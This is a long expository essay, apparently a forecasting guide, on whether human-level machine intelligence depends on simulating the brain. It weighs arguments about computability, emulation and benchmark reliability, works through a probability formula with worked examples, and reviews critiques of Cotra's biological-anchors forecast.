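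Nervous systems seem to tolerate some variation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both behave normally. A simulation may therefore not need an exact copy of any individual's wiring. But each worm's connections may compensate for one another, so a simulation that combines measurements from many animals might not work at all.

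Chaos is an objection only to predicting a particular brain's future. It doesn't affect whether a brain is computable in principle, and it matters for simulating one in practice only if the forecast requires a particular person's exact behaviour. None of the definitions of HLMI discussed so far requires that.

### Can a program learn human behaviour from examples?

Engineers could try to avoid both measurements and equations by training a neural network on human behaviour. By a well-known theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as desired, if that layer has enough units. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem shows only that suitable settings exist. It doesn't show that training on finite data will find them, which is the same gap Kalai identified.

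Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to prove that the gap cannot be closed. They imagined an engineer who can sample error-free examples of situations paired with suitable human behaviour, and who may use any learning method. She must find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves appropriately more often than chance. The advantage can be small but not negligible.

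Their theorem is that no method can do this in polynomial time. It relies on the standard assumption that no efficient algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-complete problems. The proof uses a problem that complexity theorists had already shown to be hard under this assumption. Someone receives examples and a promise that either a short program fits them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and has to decide which is true. The argument is then by contradiction:

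1. Suppose that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists.
2. Give it the examples from the hard problem, and let it produce a program.
3. Test that program on new examples.
4. If it does better than guessing, some short program must fit perfectly. If it doesn't, no short program does.
5. The method has therefore solved the hard problem quickly, which contradicts the assumption.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects to step 2. The method in step 1 has to work only on human behaviour, but step 2 gives it examples that may look nothing like human behaviour. If the method fails on those examples, that doesn't show that no short program fits, so step 4 doesn't follow. The proof works only if human behaviour could follow any distribution, and van Rooij and colleagues don't justify that assumption.

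He also describes two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that learning this particular kind of behaviour is hard. They would also have to account for the built-in tendencies that make some patterns easier than others for each learning system to find.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the theorem as a claim about human behaviour. The theorem still shows that no method can learn every possible kind of behaviour efficiently, much as no program can solve the halting problem for every program. But a method that works for human behaviour may exist. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, although they start with brains that evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find an equally good starting point for a machine.

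Language models also provide some evidence. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe them as computable partial models, for instance of mostly correct syntax. A program that usually produces grammatical sentences does far better than chance at one kind of human behaviour, so at least that kind was learnable at the scale engineers have tried. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows with problem size, or show that the rest of human behaviour is equally easy to learn.

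If someone repaired the proof, it would show that finding the program is not efficiently computable. The program could still be short and fast. A forecaster would have reason to doubt that training on behaviour alone could produce HLMI, but no reason to doubt that other methods could. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which contains far less information than the person's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up. Brain measurements could supply information that the diary lacks, and an engineer who used them would face a different problem from the one in the theorem.

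## Ask whether machine intelligence needs a simulated brain

HLMI may still be possible even if nobody can ever simulate a human brain in practice. To rule it out, a forecaster also has to assume that there is no other way to build it. Landgrebe and Smith assume this in their argument about models. Some enthusiasts for brain emulation make the milder assumption that every other kind of AI will take much longer.

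### The case that emulation comes first

The economist Robin Hanson has made the best-known case for emulation. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares a brain to a program on an old computer that someone wants to use on a new one. One approach is to watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new program that works the same way. Another is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so the old program runs as before without anyone having to understand it.

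According to Hanson, emulating a brain would take cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. He says none of these is good enough yet, but all of them probably will be within roughly a century. The approach is attractive because engineers can work on each one without a theory of intelligence. Judging by the rate of progress in other AI, he predicts in *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation) that it will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrive.

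Suppose that emulations arrive in 2116, when other AI is halfway to human level after 160 years of steady progress since the field began in 1956. Other AI would then reach human level in 2276. So even on Hanson's view, HLMI would still come if emulation proved impossible in practice, but much later. The prediction is fragile, because it depends on how one measures "halfway" and on progress staying steady.

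The comparison with an old computer makes emulation look easier than it is. The computer's makers documented what each instruction does, so someone writing an emulator can look it up. Nobody has a manual like that for brain cells. Hanson's approach doesn't require understanding thought, but it still requires accurate models of the cells, which researchers don't yet have.

### Chalmers's argument from emulation

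The philosopher David Chalmers gives two separate arguments that people will build AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states the first as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

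"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ besides the brain seems to be one. Someone could reject premise 1 by holding that a non-physical mind steers the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

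He gives two reasons for premise 2. The first is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, so it can emulate any machine by simulating the processes inside it. This shows only that the brain is computable in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating every molecule would take 10^43 FLOPS, and nobody has the "capacity" to do that in any useful sense. The premise therefore depends on his second reason, that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines and he sees no limit to this progress. The cost of computing and the difficulty of measuring living brains are both possible limits.

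Chalmers says in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of capacity, and that the choice hardly matters for his purposes, but it does matter for a forecast. If a shortage counts as a lack of capacity, premise 2 is false. If it counts as a defeater, the premise may be true, but "absent defeaters" then excludes the case that worries the forecaster.

Premise 3 is the safest because an emulation, by definition, approximately reproduces a brain's patterns of behaviour, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Someone who thinks an emulation would have no mind can therefore still accept the argument. Chalmers also doesn't require AI to be a computer program, so a device that used Penrose's uncomputable physics would count as AI.

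### His argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument doesn't mention simulation at all:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Premise 2 rests on the idea that evolution works without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to get the same result much faster. Even if simulating a brain would take too much computing power, that would not weaken this argument, because engineers might find a way to build intelligent machines without copying the brain.

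An opponent could reply that evolution needed a history too complex to repeat, or enormous luck. Chalmers responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks evolution needed a near-miracle then has to deny premise 1, which Chalmers considers plausible.

However, it is hard to rule out that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his warning that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that it was likely. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in 10^20, everyone who asked how likely it was would live on one of those planets and see what we see. Philosophers disagree about how far this undermines the inference, but it makes premise 2 less secure than it looks.

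Replaying evolution on a computer would also be extremely expensive. According to a participant in the discussion, Bostrom estimates that it would take a machine of 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPS running for a year. The participant reckoned that $500 billion would buy about 10^20 FLOPS for a year. At El Capitan's price, the same money now buys about 10^21 FLOPS, which is still too little by a factor of 10^9 to 10^19. Another participant pointed out that the estimate covers only the animals' neurons. The computer would also have to work out how well each animal did, and that could take more computation than the neurons.

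The search could be much more efficient than evolution was. Evolution tries random mutations and keeps those that help. Engineers train neural networks with gradient descent, which calculates how to change each setting to reduce the network's errors. The participant who made the $500 billion comparison thought this alone might save a factor of 10^10. The lowest estimate would then be affordable, but the highest would still be a billion times too expensive. The argument therefore supports machine learning better than it supports simulated evolution.

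Chalmers says neither argument shows how people will first achieve AI. He lists emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes, and doubts only the last. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put its probability before 2100 at over one-half. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, not building fast enough hardware.

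### Three routes to human-level AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes and the technologies each requires. All three need computing hardware. The last column of the table adds what happens to each route if nobody can simulate a brain.

| Route | Method | Needs besides hardware | If nobody can simulate a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
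| De novo AGI | Programmers devise algorithms that produce intelligence | AI research, such as machine learning | Unaffected |
| Neuromorphic AGI | Researchers study the brain and borrow some key features of its design | A conceptual understanding of how the brain works | Possibly harder, but still open |
| Whole brain emulation | Researchers scan a particular person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it | Detailed neuroscience and, in Eth's view, nanoscale probes | Closed |

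The probes would be tiny sensors that record what happens inside very large numbers of synapses at once in a living brain. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's information processing takes place inside cells. He also expects emulation to require more hardware than a neuromorphic design, because it has to simulate many details that a looser design can omit. Simulating a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, would fall somewhere between the two.

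"Neuromorphic" can cause confusion. Eth uses it for designs loosely based on the brain. The Uncertain Future used it for a detailed brain simulation, which is much closer to emulation. Engineers also use it for computer chips that imitate some features of neurons, whatever software runs on them.

Eth says that advanced enough hardware and AI research seem sufficient for de novo AGI. This is nearly true by definition, because he counts only work that brings de novo AGI closer as "AI research". Still, it does show that de novo AGI doesn't have to wait for brain scanners. Emulation could benefit from AI progress, since Eth expects better algorithms to help with chip design and neuroscience. Someone who expects emulation only after a long period of AI progress should therefore ask whether that progress would produce HLMI first.

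### Why simulation cost is a ceiling

Suppose that a brain simulation takes 10^22 FLOPS to run and is capable enough to count as HLMI. The cheapest program that counts as HLMI then needs at most 10^22 FLOPS, because the simulation is itself such a program. In symbols, let P be the set of all programs that are capable enough, and let c(p) be the cost of running program p. If a simulation s belongs to P, then

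min c(p) ≤ c(s), where the minimum is over all programs p in P.

The inequality gives no lower limit. Some other program in P might run on 10^15 FLOPS, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, or the simulation might need the least compute of any program in P. So even if simulating a brain takes 10^22 FLOPS, it doesn't follow that human-level AI needs that much.

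The ceiling holds only if the simulation is capable enough. The computing power needed to run a model that can't learn, for example, might have no bearing on HLMI. The ceiling also applies only to the computing power needed to run a program. A program that needs 10^15 FLOPS may exist and still be harder to find than a brain is to copy, like Kalai's hypothetical program.

A high estimate of simulation cost should still make a forecaster somewhat less confident. Someone who believes a simulation needs 10^18 FLOPS has a fallback, because people could eventually afford to copy a brain if every other approach fails. If the figure is 10^25, that fallback is gone, because even the largest government project couldn't pay for the simulation on conventional chips. But the higher figure doesn't make the other approaches more expensive.

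To show that HLMI itself requires too much computing power, someone would need a lower limit that holds for every program that could achieve it. Any such program must at least read its instructions and write its answers, but this takes almost no computing power. The conjecture that the resources needed to pass the Turing test grow exponentially would give a much higher limit, but no compelling evidence supports it.

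### A chip simulated transistor by transistor

The MOS 6502 microprocessor shows how much more computation it can take to simulate a machine than to do the same job directly. The 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical chip, the 6507. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a team called Visual6502 reconstructed the 6507 in much the same way as other researchers map a brain. The team dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the circuits, partly with software and partly by hand. This gave them a complete wiring diagram with 3,510 transistors.

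A simulator based on this diagram calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. It is accurate enough to run classic video games, and it generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second about the chip's state. A user can play a game on it even if no one knows what the chip's instructions mean.

A program can also imitate the chip one instruction at a time. Between instructions, it has to store only the contents of memory and the seven bytes in the chip's registers. If the transistor simulator checks every transistor once per clock cycle, it makes about 7,000 checks to run an instruction that adds two numbers in two cycles. The instruction-level program looks up the instruction, adds the numbers and updates a few registers, in perhaps 20 operations. On these illustrative figures, it does about 1/350 as much work. Someone who only wants to play the game can save even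 more work by rewriting it for a modern phone, which avoids imitating the chip at all.

A sceptic can fairly object that the 6502 is an unusually favourable case, because its designers intended programmers to ignore the transistors and published the instruction set. Nobody designed the brain to have a simple description. The example therefore shows that a simulation can take vastly more computation than the most efficient program for the same job, but it doesn't show that this is true of the brain.

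### Does the brain's efficiency depend on its material?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta turns this difference between brains and computers into the most serious objection to expecting a cheap program. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, asks whether what a system does can be reproduced in another material at a realistic cost. She calls a system's functionality practically medium independent if it has a formal description that meets two conditions:

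1. People can feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells.
2. The description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that researchers have observed in the system.

Digital computers meet both conditions. Chirimuuta thinks brains do not, because no description of a brain meets both. Current neural network models are feasible to run, but they leave out the brain's chemistry, including the processes that change synapses during learning. A description that included the molecules might account for everything the brain does, but she argues that no digital computer could feasibly run it.

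She argues from evolution that the chemistry matters, and illustrates the argument with a forearm that someone uses to send signals. If the only signals are "up" and "down", each position of the arm carries one bit. If the receiver can distinguish 16 angles, each position carries four bits. The arm hasn't changed, but the code now uses more of its physical properties. That makes the code harder to transfer to another object, since a lamp that is either on or off can replace the two-position arm but not the 16-position one.

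Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution favoured nervous systems that carried as much information as possible with little energy. According to Chirimuuta, the only way to do this was to exploit whatever useful properties cells already had. Most signalling in the brain uses local chemical reactions, which need little energy. Electrical spikes need more, and the brain uses them for fast, precise signals over long distances. If the fine details of the material made no difference to thinking, the brain would be wasting capacity. Digital computers do waste capacity in this way, and they also use energy to stop irrelevant properties from interfering, for example by running fans so that heat doesn't disturb the circuits.

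This is a good reply to a common version of the existence proof, which holds that a program as capable as a brain must be cheap to run because a brain runs on about 20 watts. A brain is not a program, so its energy use doesn't set an upper limit on what a program would cost to run. Only a program can set that limit, and a simulation that includes the brain's chemistry would take 10^25 FLOPS or more, which would be unaffordable on conventional chips. Chirimuuta may well be right that nobody will ever run such a simulation on a digital computer.

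Her argument does not show that HLMI would need as much computation as simulating a brain. Condition 2 requires a description that covers all of the brain's known cognitive capacities, whereas HLMI only has to perform the required tasks. She also defines human-like AGI as having consciousness and understanding, achieved by approximating the brain's algorithms. She allows that artificial neural networks might have, or already have, an "alien form of information processing" that we may wish to call intelligence. A forecaster who defines HLMI by the tasks it performs can accept her whole argument and still expect HLMI soon.

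The brain's efficiency also does not show that a machine must simulate its chemical details. Suppose a particular protein lets a synapse multiply two signals using little energy. A chip can multiply the same signals without simulating the protein. The chip will use more energy, and the important question is how much more. Chirimuuta does not estimate the resources needed to simulate the chemistry, but suggests this as a subject for further work. She also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and cites a study in which a very simple model of part of the cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

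A machine can be useful to an employer even if it wastes far more energy than an evolving brain could. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 20-watt brain uses about a fifth of a cent of energy an hour. A machine that used a thousand times as much power would cost $2 an hour in electricity. It could still compete with a worker who earns $20 an hour, provided its hardware cost less than $18 an hour. Chirimuuta cites a comparison between the brain's 17 watts and a large computing cluster's 2 megawatts, about 120,000 times as much. But a cluster can work on many jobs at once, so the comparison doesn't measure the energy used per job.

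Chirimuuta concludes that synthetic biology and artificial life offer the only feasible path to human-like AGI, though she considers this path technically unrealistic for now. Whether a machine made of living cells would count as HLMI depends on the forecast. The Uncertain Future's opening question was about non-biological AI, so such a machine would not count, but a definition based only on performance might include it.

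### Which route experts expect first

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The survey was about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind.

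| Type of system | Median probability that it could have experiences in principle | Median probability that it will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum systems | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

The main reason for the reversal was that machine learning systems already exist and attract far more investment, while large brain simulation projects have failed to meet their goals. Some respondents thought that emulations would come first only if machine learning stalled. If we use the mean answers instead of the medians and assume that digital minds will eventually exist, brain simulation has about a 23% chance of being first and machine learning about 61%.

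These figures are probably higher than the chance that brain simulation will be the first route to HLMI. A machine learning system that did every job but felt nothing would be HLMI without being a digital mind, and a brain simulation could still become the first digital mind years later. 89% of the respondents thought that digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. A more direct estimate is the 1% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to emulation being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

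An older survey shows how much the answer can depend on who is asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that in 2012 and 2013, 170 respondents chose one or more research approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 29% overall and 46% of those who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers. Respondents who chose emulation did not necessarily expect it to succeed first, since work on it might contribute to some other design. Artificial neural networks, which today's language models use, came fourth with 40%, behind cognitive science, integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience.

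### What machines do without a simulated brain

Language models learn from examples, mostly text, and do not simulate brains. If they can already do a large share of intellectual work, that is evidence that HLMI doesn't require simulating a brain. Much of the evidence for what they can do comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that the scores are unreliable.

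Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to repair a project's code so that it passes the project's tests. The best systems came to solve nearly 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset whose problems people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these results. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a sign that material from the benchmark was in the models' training data.

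Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems elsewhere. In one study, researchers hid some of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and commercial models could guess what they were, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Both cases fit Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

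Memorised solutions raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI found that some of the tests reject correct solutions, which lowers the score. The audit therefore shows that the score is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the true figure must be far below 80%.

A better check is a test that models can't have memorised. Landgrebe and Smith cite SWE-bench Pro, which they describe as using private commercial code. When it came out in 2025, leading models solved about 23% of its problems, while similar models solved over 70% of those in SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that some of the drop is due to longer and harder problems. If the code was private, the models can't have solved that 23% by remembering the official solutions. That result is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of text absent from their training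 material.

Real work can also test whether machine intelligence needs a simulated brain. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that three language models did most of the drafting, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The models can't have memorised the report, because it didn't exist when they were trained. This is only one example, and readers can't tell how much people had to correct. But it shows language models doing a substantial part of a policy researcher's job without anyone simulating a brain.

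Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe language models as very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. Without that review, they say, errors too often raise maintenance costs or cause outages. This limit is important for a forecast that uses the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task unaided. A model that needs an engineer to check its work doesn't meet that definition, even if it is extremely useful.

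Sarma and colleagues agree that contamination is a problem, and add that AI systems often reach the maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years. They recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that a computer generates on the spot, and tests that an independent body keeps secret. They also suggest tracking time horizons, a measure associated with the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own, usually measured by how long the tasks take skilled people.

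Time horizons depend less on any single benchmark score, but they have other weaknesses. METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and most jobs require greater reliability. The tasks also need clear goals so that evaluators can mark the results, whereas goals at work are often vague or change halfway through. Once a model can do nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, the measure can no longer show how much further its abilities extend.

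Contamination is a reason to discount particular scores. Landgrebe and Smith say that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but don't show that it is impossible, and they accept that models achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests that resist contamination. Those results count against the assumption that HLMI requires a simulated brain. Each job that a language model learns to do didn't require a model of the brain, though the remaining jobs may be harder to learn.

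## Put the answer into a probability

A forecaster now has views on whether a brain is computable in principle, whether anyone will manage to simulate one, and what machines can do without a simulated brain. To combine them into one probability, the forecaster fixes a definition of HLMI and a date, then gives each view its own place in a formula, because the worst mistakes come from counting a doubt about one question as a doubt about another.

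### The formula

Three letters stand for the three claims:

- C: the brain is computable in principle.
- E: emulation delivers HLMI by the date.
- O: another route delivers HLMI by the date.

The probability of HLMI by the date is then

P(HLMI) = P(C) × P(E or O | C) + P(not C) × P(O | not C)

where the upright bar means "given that". The first product covers the case in which the brain is computable, so that either route could succeed. The second covers the case in which no program could reproduce a brain, so emulation drops out.

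The estimate still includes other routes to HLMI, because HLMI requires machines to do certain tasks, and a task can be computable even if a brain's way of doing it is not. For example, a contract is a finite string of text that a program might produce, even if what happens in a lawyer's brain when she drafts one is not computable. O also covers programs that are loosely modelled on an uncomputable brain and do the job without reproducing it. P(O | not C) should probably be lower than P(O | C), though, since some jobs might depend on whatever the brain does that programs can't.

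Penrose's claim that the brain follows an uncomputable law belongs in P(C). The cost of simulation, missing brain data and inadequate models of neurons belong in P(E | C). Doubts about machine learning belong in the two O terms.

Leaving 5% for "not C" does little harm, even if the forecast defines HLMI by behaviour and a forecaster convinced by Aaronson's giant table of replies may want to set P(C) at 1. The Uncertain Future advises its users that giving 5% to something that later looks like one in a million is a much milder error than the reverse.

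### Two forecasters who agree about the brain

Suppose Anna and Ben both set P(C) at 0.95 and P(E | C) at 0.05. They think a brain is almost certainly computable in principle, and that emulation almost certainly won't deliver HLMI by the date. They disagree only about other routes. Anna gives these a 50% chance if the brain is computable and 30% if it isn't. Ben gives them 2% either way. His view is closer to that of Hanson, who expected other AI to be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive.

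If E and O are independent given C, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 minus the chance that both fail. For Anna:

1. Given C, both routes fail with probability 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.525.
2. Multiplying by P(C) gives 0.95 × 0.525 ≈ 0.499.
3. If the brain is not computable, the contribution is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015.
4. The total is about 0.514, or 51%.

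| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| E, given C | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| O, given C | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| O, given not C | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| HLMI by the date | 51% | 6.7% |
| HLMI by the date, with emulation ruled out | 49% | 2% |

If both became certain that nobody will simulate a brain by the date, Anna's forecast would hardly change, while Ben's would fall by more than two-thirds. Ruling out emulation lowers the forecast by P(C) × P(E | C) × (1 − P(O | C)). The last factor is the chance that other routes fail, since emulation adds to the total only when nothing else has worked. Whether a brain can be simulated in practice therefore matters much more to people who expect little from other routes than to those who think machine learning has an even chance.

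Even Anna's forecast depends less on computability in principle than one might expect. If she lowered P(C) from 0.95 to 0.5, her total would fall only to about 41%, because she still gives other routes a 30% chance if the brain is uncomputable. Halving P(O | C) instead would lower her total to about 29%.

### Entering cost as impossibility

Some models, such as The Uncertain Future, have no separate term for an uncomputable brain and multiply everything by a single answer about possibility in principle. If that answer is 0.95, Anna's forecast would be 0.95 × 0.525, or about 50%.

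Now suppose she decides that simulating a brain is hopelessly impractical and enters 5% for possibility in principle. The forecast becomes 0.05 × 0.525, or 2.6%. She has changed her mind only about emulation, but the 5% also multiplies the chance that machine learning succeeds. If she had left the 0.95 alone and set P(E | C) to zero, the forecast would have been 47.5%. Her new belief should have lowered the forecast by about 2 percentage points, but changing the wrong probability lowered it by 47.

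The longer formula reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With P(C) at 0.05, Anna's total would be about 31%, nearly all of it from the case in which the brain is uncomputable. That figure is also wrong, because she doesn't believe the brain is uncomputable.

Anna would catch the mistake by estimating the overall probability directly as well as piece by piece, as The Uncertain Future recommends. If the two estimates differ wildly, at least one is wrong. She thinks other routes have about an even chance, so a result of 2.6% should lead her to recheck her inputs.

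### Other errors and their direction

Counting cost twice also makes a forecast too low. If a 5% estimate for emulation already includes a one-in-ten chance that anyone can afford the simulation, a forecaster who multiplies by one in ten again because simulations are expensive gets 0.5%. This mistake is easy to make when the definition of HLMI includes a price, as the AI Impacts definition does. Using two cost factors is valid if the first is the chance that somebody can afford to run a simulation, and the second is the chance that, if so, it costs less than human wages.

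Reading "in principle" as "soon" has the opposite effect. A forecaster who makes this error reasons that because the brain is 95% likely to be computable, emulation is 95% likely to work by the date. The table applies both errors to Anna and Ben.

| Error | Value entered for E, given C | Anna | Ben | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 51% | 6.7% | – |
| Counting cost twice | 0.005 | 49% | 2.5% | Too low |
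| Reading "in principle" as "soon" | 0.95 | 94% | 90% | Too high |

Treating correlated inputs as independent can push a forecast either way. Emulation needs affordable hardware and a good enough model of the brain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coarse simulation is enough. If it is, each requirement has a 50% chance of being met by the date. If fine detail is necessary, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over the two cases, each requirement has a 30% chance, and multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 gives 9%. The correct figure is 13%, the average of 25% (0.5 × 0.5) and 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Assuming independence makes the result too low when all the requirements must be met and they tend to be met together.

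For alternatives, of which only one has to succeed, the error goes the other way. Eth expects progress in AI to help with chip design and neuroscience, so emulation is more likely to succeed in the same futures as other routes. In the extreme case, emulation succeeds only if another route does too, and then it adds nothing to the total. Anna's forecast would be 49% instead of 51%, and Ben's 4.9% instead of 6.7%. (Ben's doesn't fall to 2%, because his 5% for emulation is higher than his 2% for other routes, so the overlap can't be complete.)

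The Uncertain Future's makers also pointed out that a user may be too optimistic or too pessimistic about every technology at once. Errors in separate inputs then add up instead of cancelling out. A model that treats the inputs as independent will give too little probability to very early and very late dates, even if its middle estimate is about right.

### The brain as a yardstick

Estimates of the brain's computing power can inform O as well as E. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), in which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI". In an interview on AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This differs from HLMI,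 although a machine that met either definition might well meet the other.

Her method doesn't simulate a brain. It uses the brain to guess how large a neural network would have to be, then asks how much computation it would take to train one of that size. For the anchors based on neural networks, the steps are:

1. Take 10^15 FLOPS as a central estimate for the brain, and allow the machine ten times as much (10^16) because human designs may be less efficient.
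2. Estimate the number of parameters, the adjustable settings in the network. Existing networks suggested about one parameter for every 30 operations per second, which gives 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in a brain.
3. Estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs. Cotra assumed that the number grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8.
4. Estimate how much experience each example has to contain. She called this the effective horizon length and considered values from one second to several years.

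Multiplying these together gives

training FLOP = F × H × K × N^0.8

where F is the number of operations per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, N is the number of parameters and K is a constant. (FLOP without the S is a total number of operations, not a speed.) Depending on the horizon length, the median came out between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Learning to write plausible English might need only a second or so of experience per example, but learning how to master a new skill might need months.

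She weighted these estimates together with three others:

| Anchor | Assumption | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine can learn about as efficiently as a growing child | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network, with seconds or minutes of experience per example | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network, with hours or days per example | 30% |
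| Long horizon | A brain-like network, with months or years per example | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animals' nervous systems have ever performed | 10% |
| None of these | Even the evolution estimate is too low | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a tiny worm's (10^4 FLOPS). Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. If even this much computation was not enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

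Finally, she projected when somebody could afford the training, given trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms. The blog Cold Takes cautioned that the model "acts as if" computing power were the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't. She was estimating the formula's O from a fact about brains. Her method needs no brain scans or models of neurons, so the obstacles to emulation don't apply to it.

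### What critics said and what went wrong

Some critics thought the anchors had too little to do with AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted them and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, according to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

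*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, an essay on LessWrong, argues against averaging over several anchors. If five guesses in a chain are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five, which is good for a rough estimate. But one guess wrong by a factor of a million ruins the product. The essay argues that averaging helps only if the process that produced the anchors is sound, and it cites the worms in the evolution anchor as a sign that this one wasn't.

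A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a related weakness in how Cotra compared machines with brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports that her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given nearly the same answer for the AI algorithms of 2000 or 2040, so they were weak evidence about those of 2020.

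The error that hurt the forecast most was in its estimate of algorithmic progress, not in anything about the brain. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but the research group Epoch AI later put the figure at 3.0. Over five years, Epoch's rate gives a 243-fold improvement, compared with less than fourfold at Cotra's. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. The blogger Nostalgebraist had already pointed out how thin this evidence was. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

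Astral Codex Ten adds that the choice of anchors made little difference, because dropping all but the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. The LessWrong essay replies that two absurd estimates that happen to cancel out are no reason to trust the rest. This is a fair objection, since agreement between the average and the middle anchor doesn't show that the middle anchor is right. Nobody can check that until someone trains a transformative model. The history does show that a forecast can be wrong by decades because of an input unrelated to brains.

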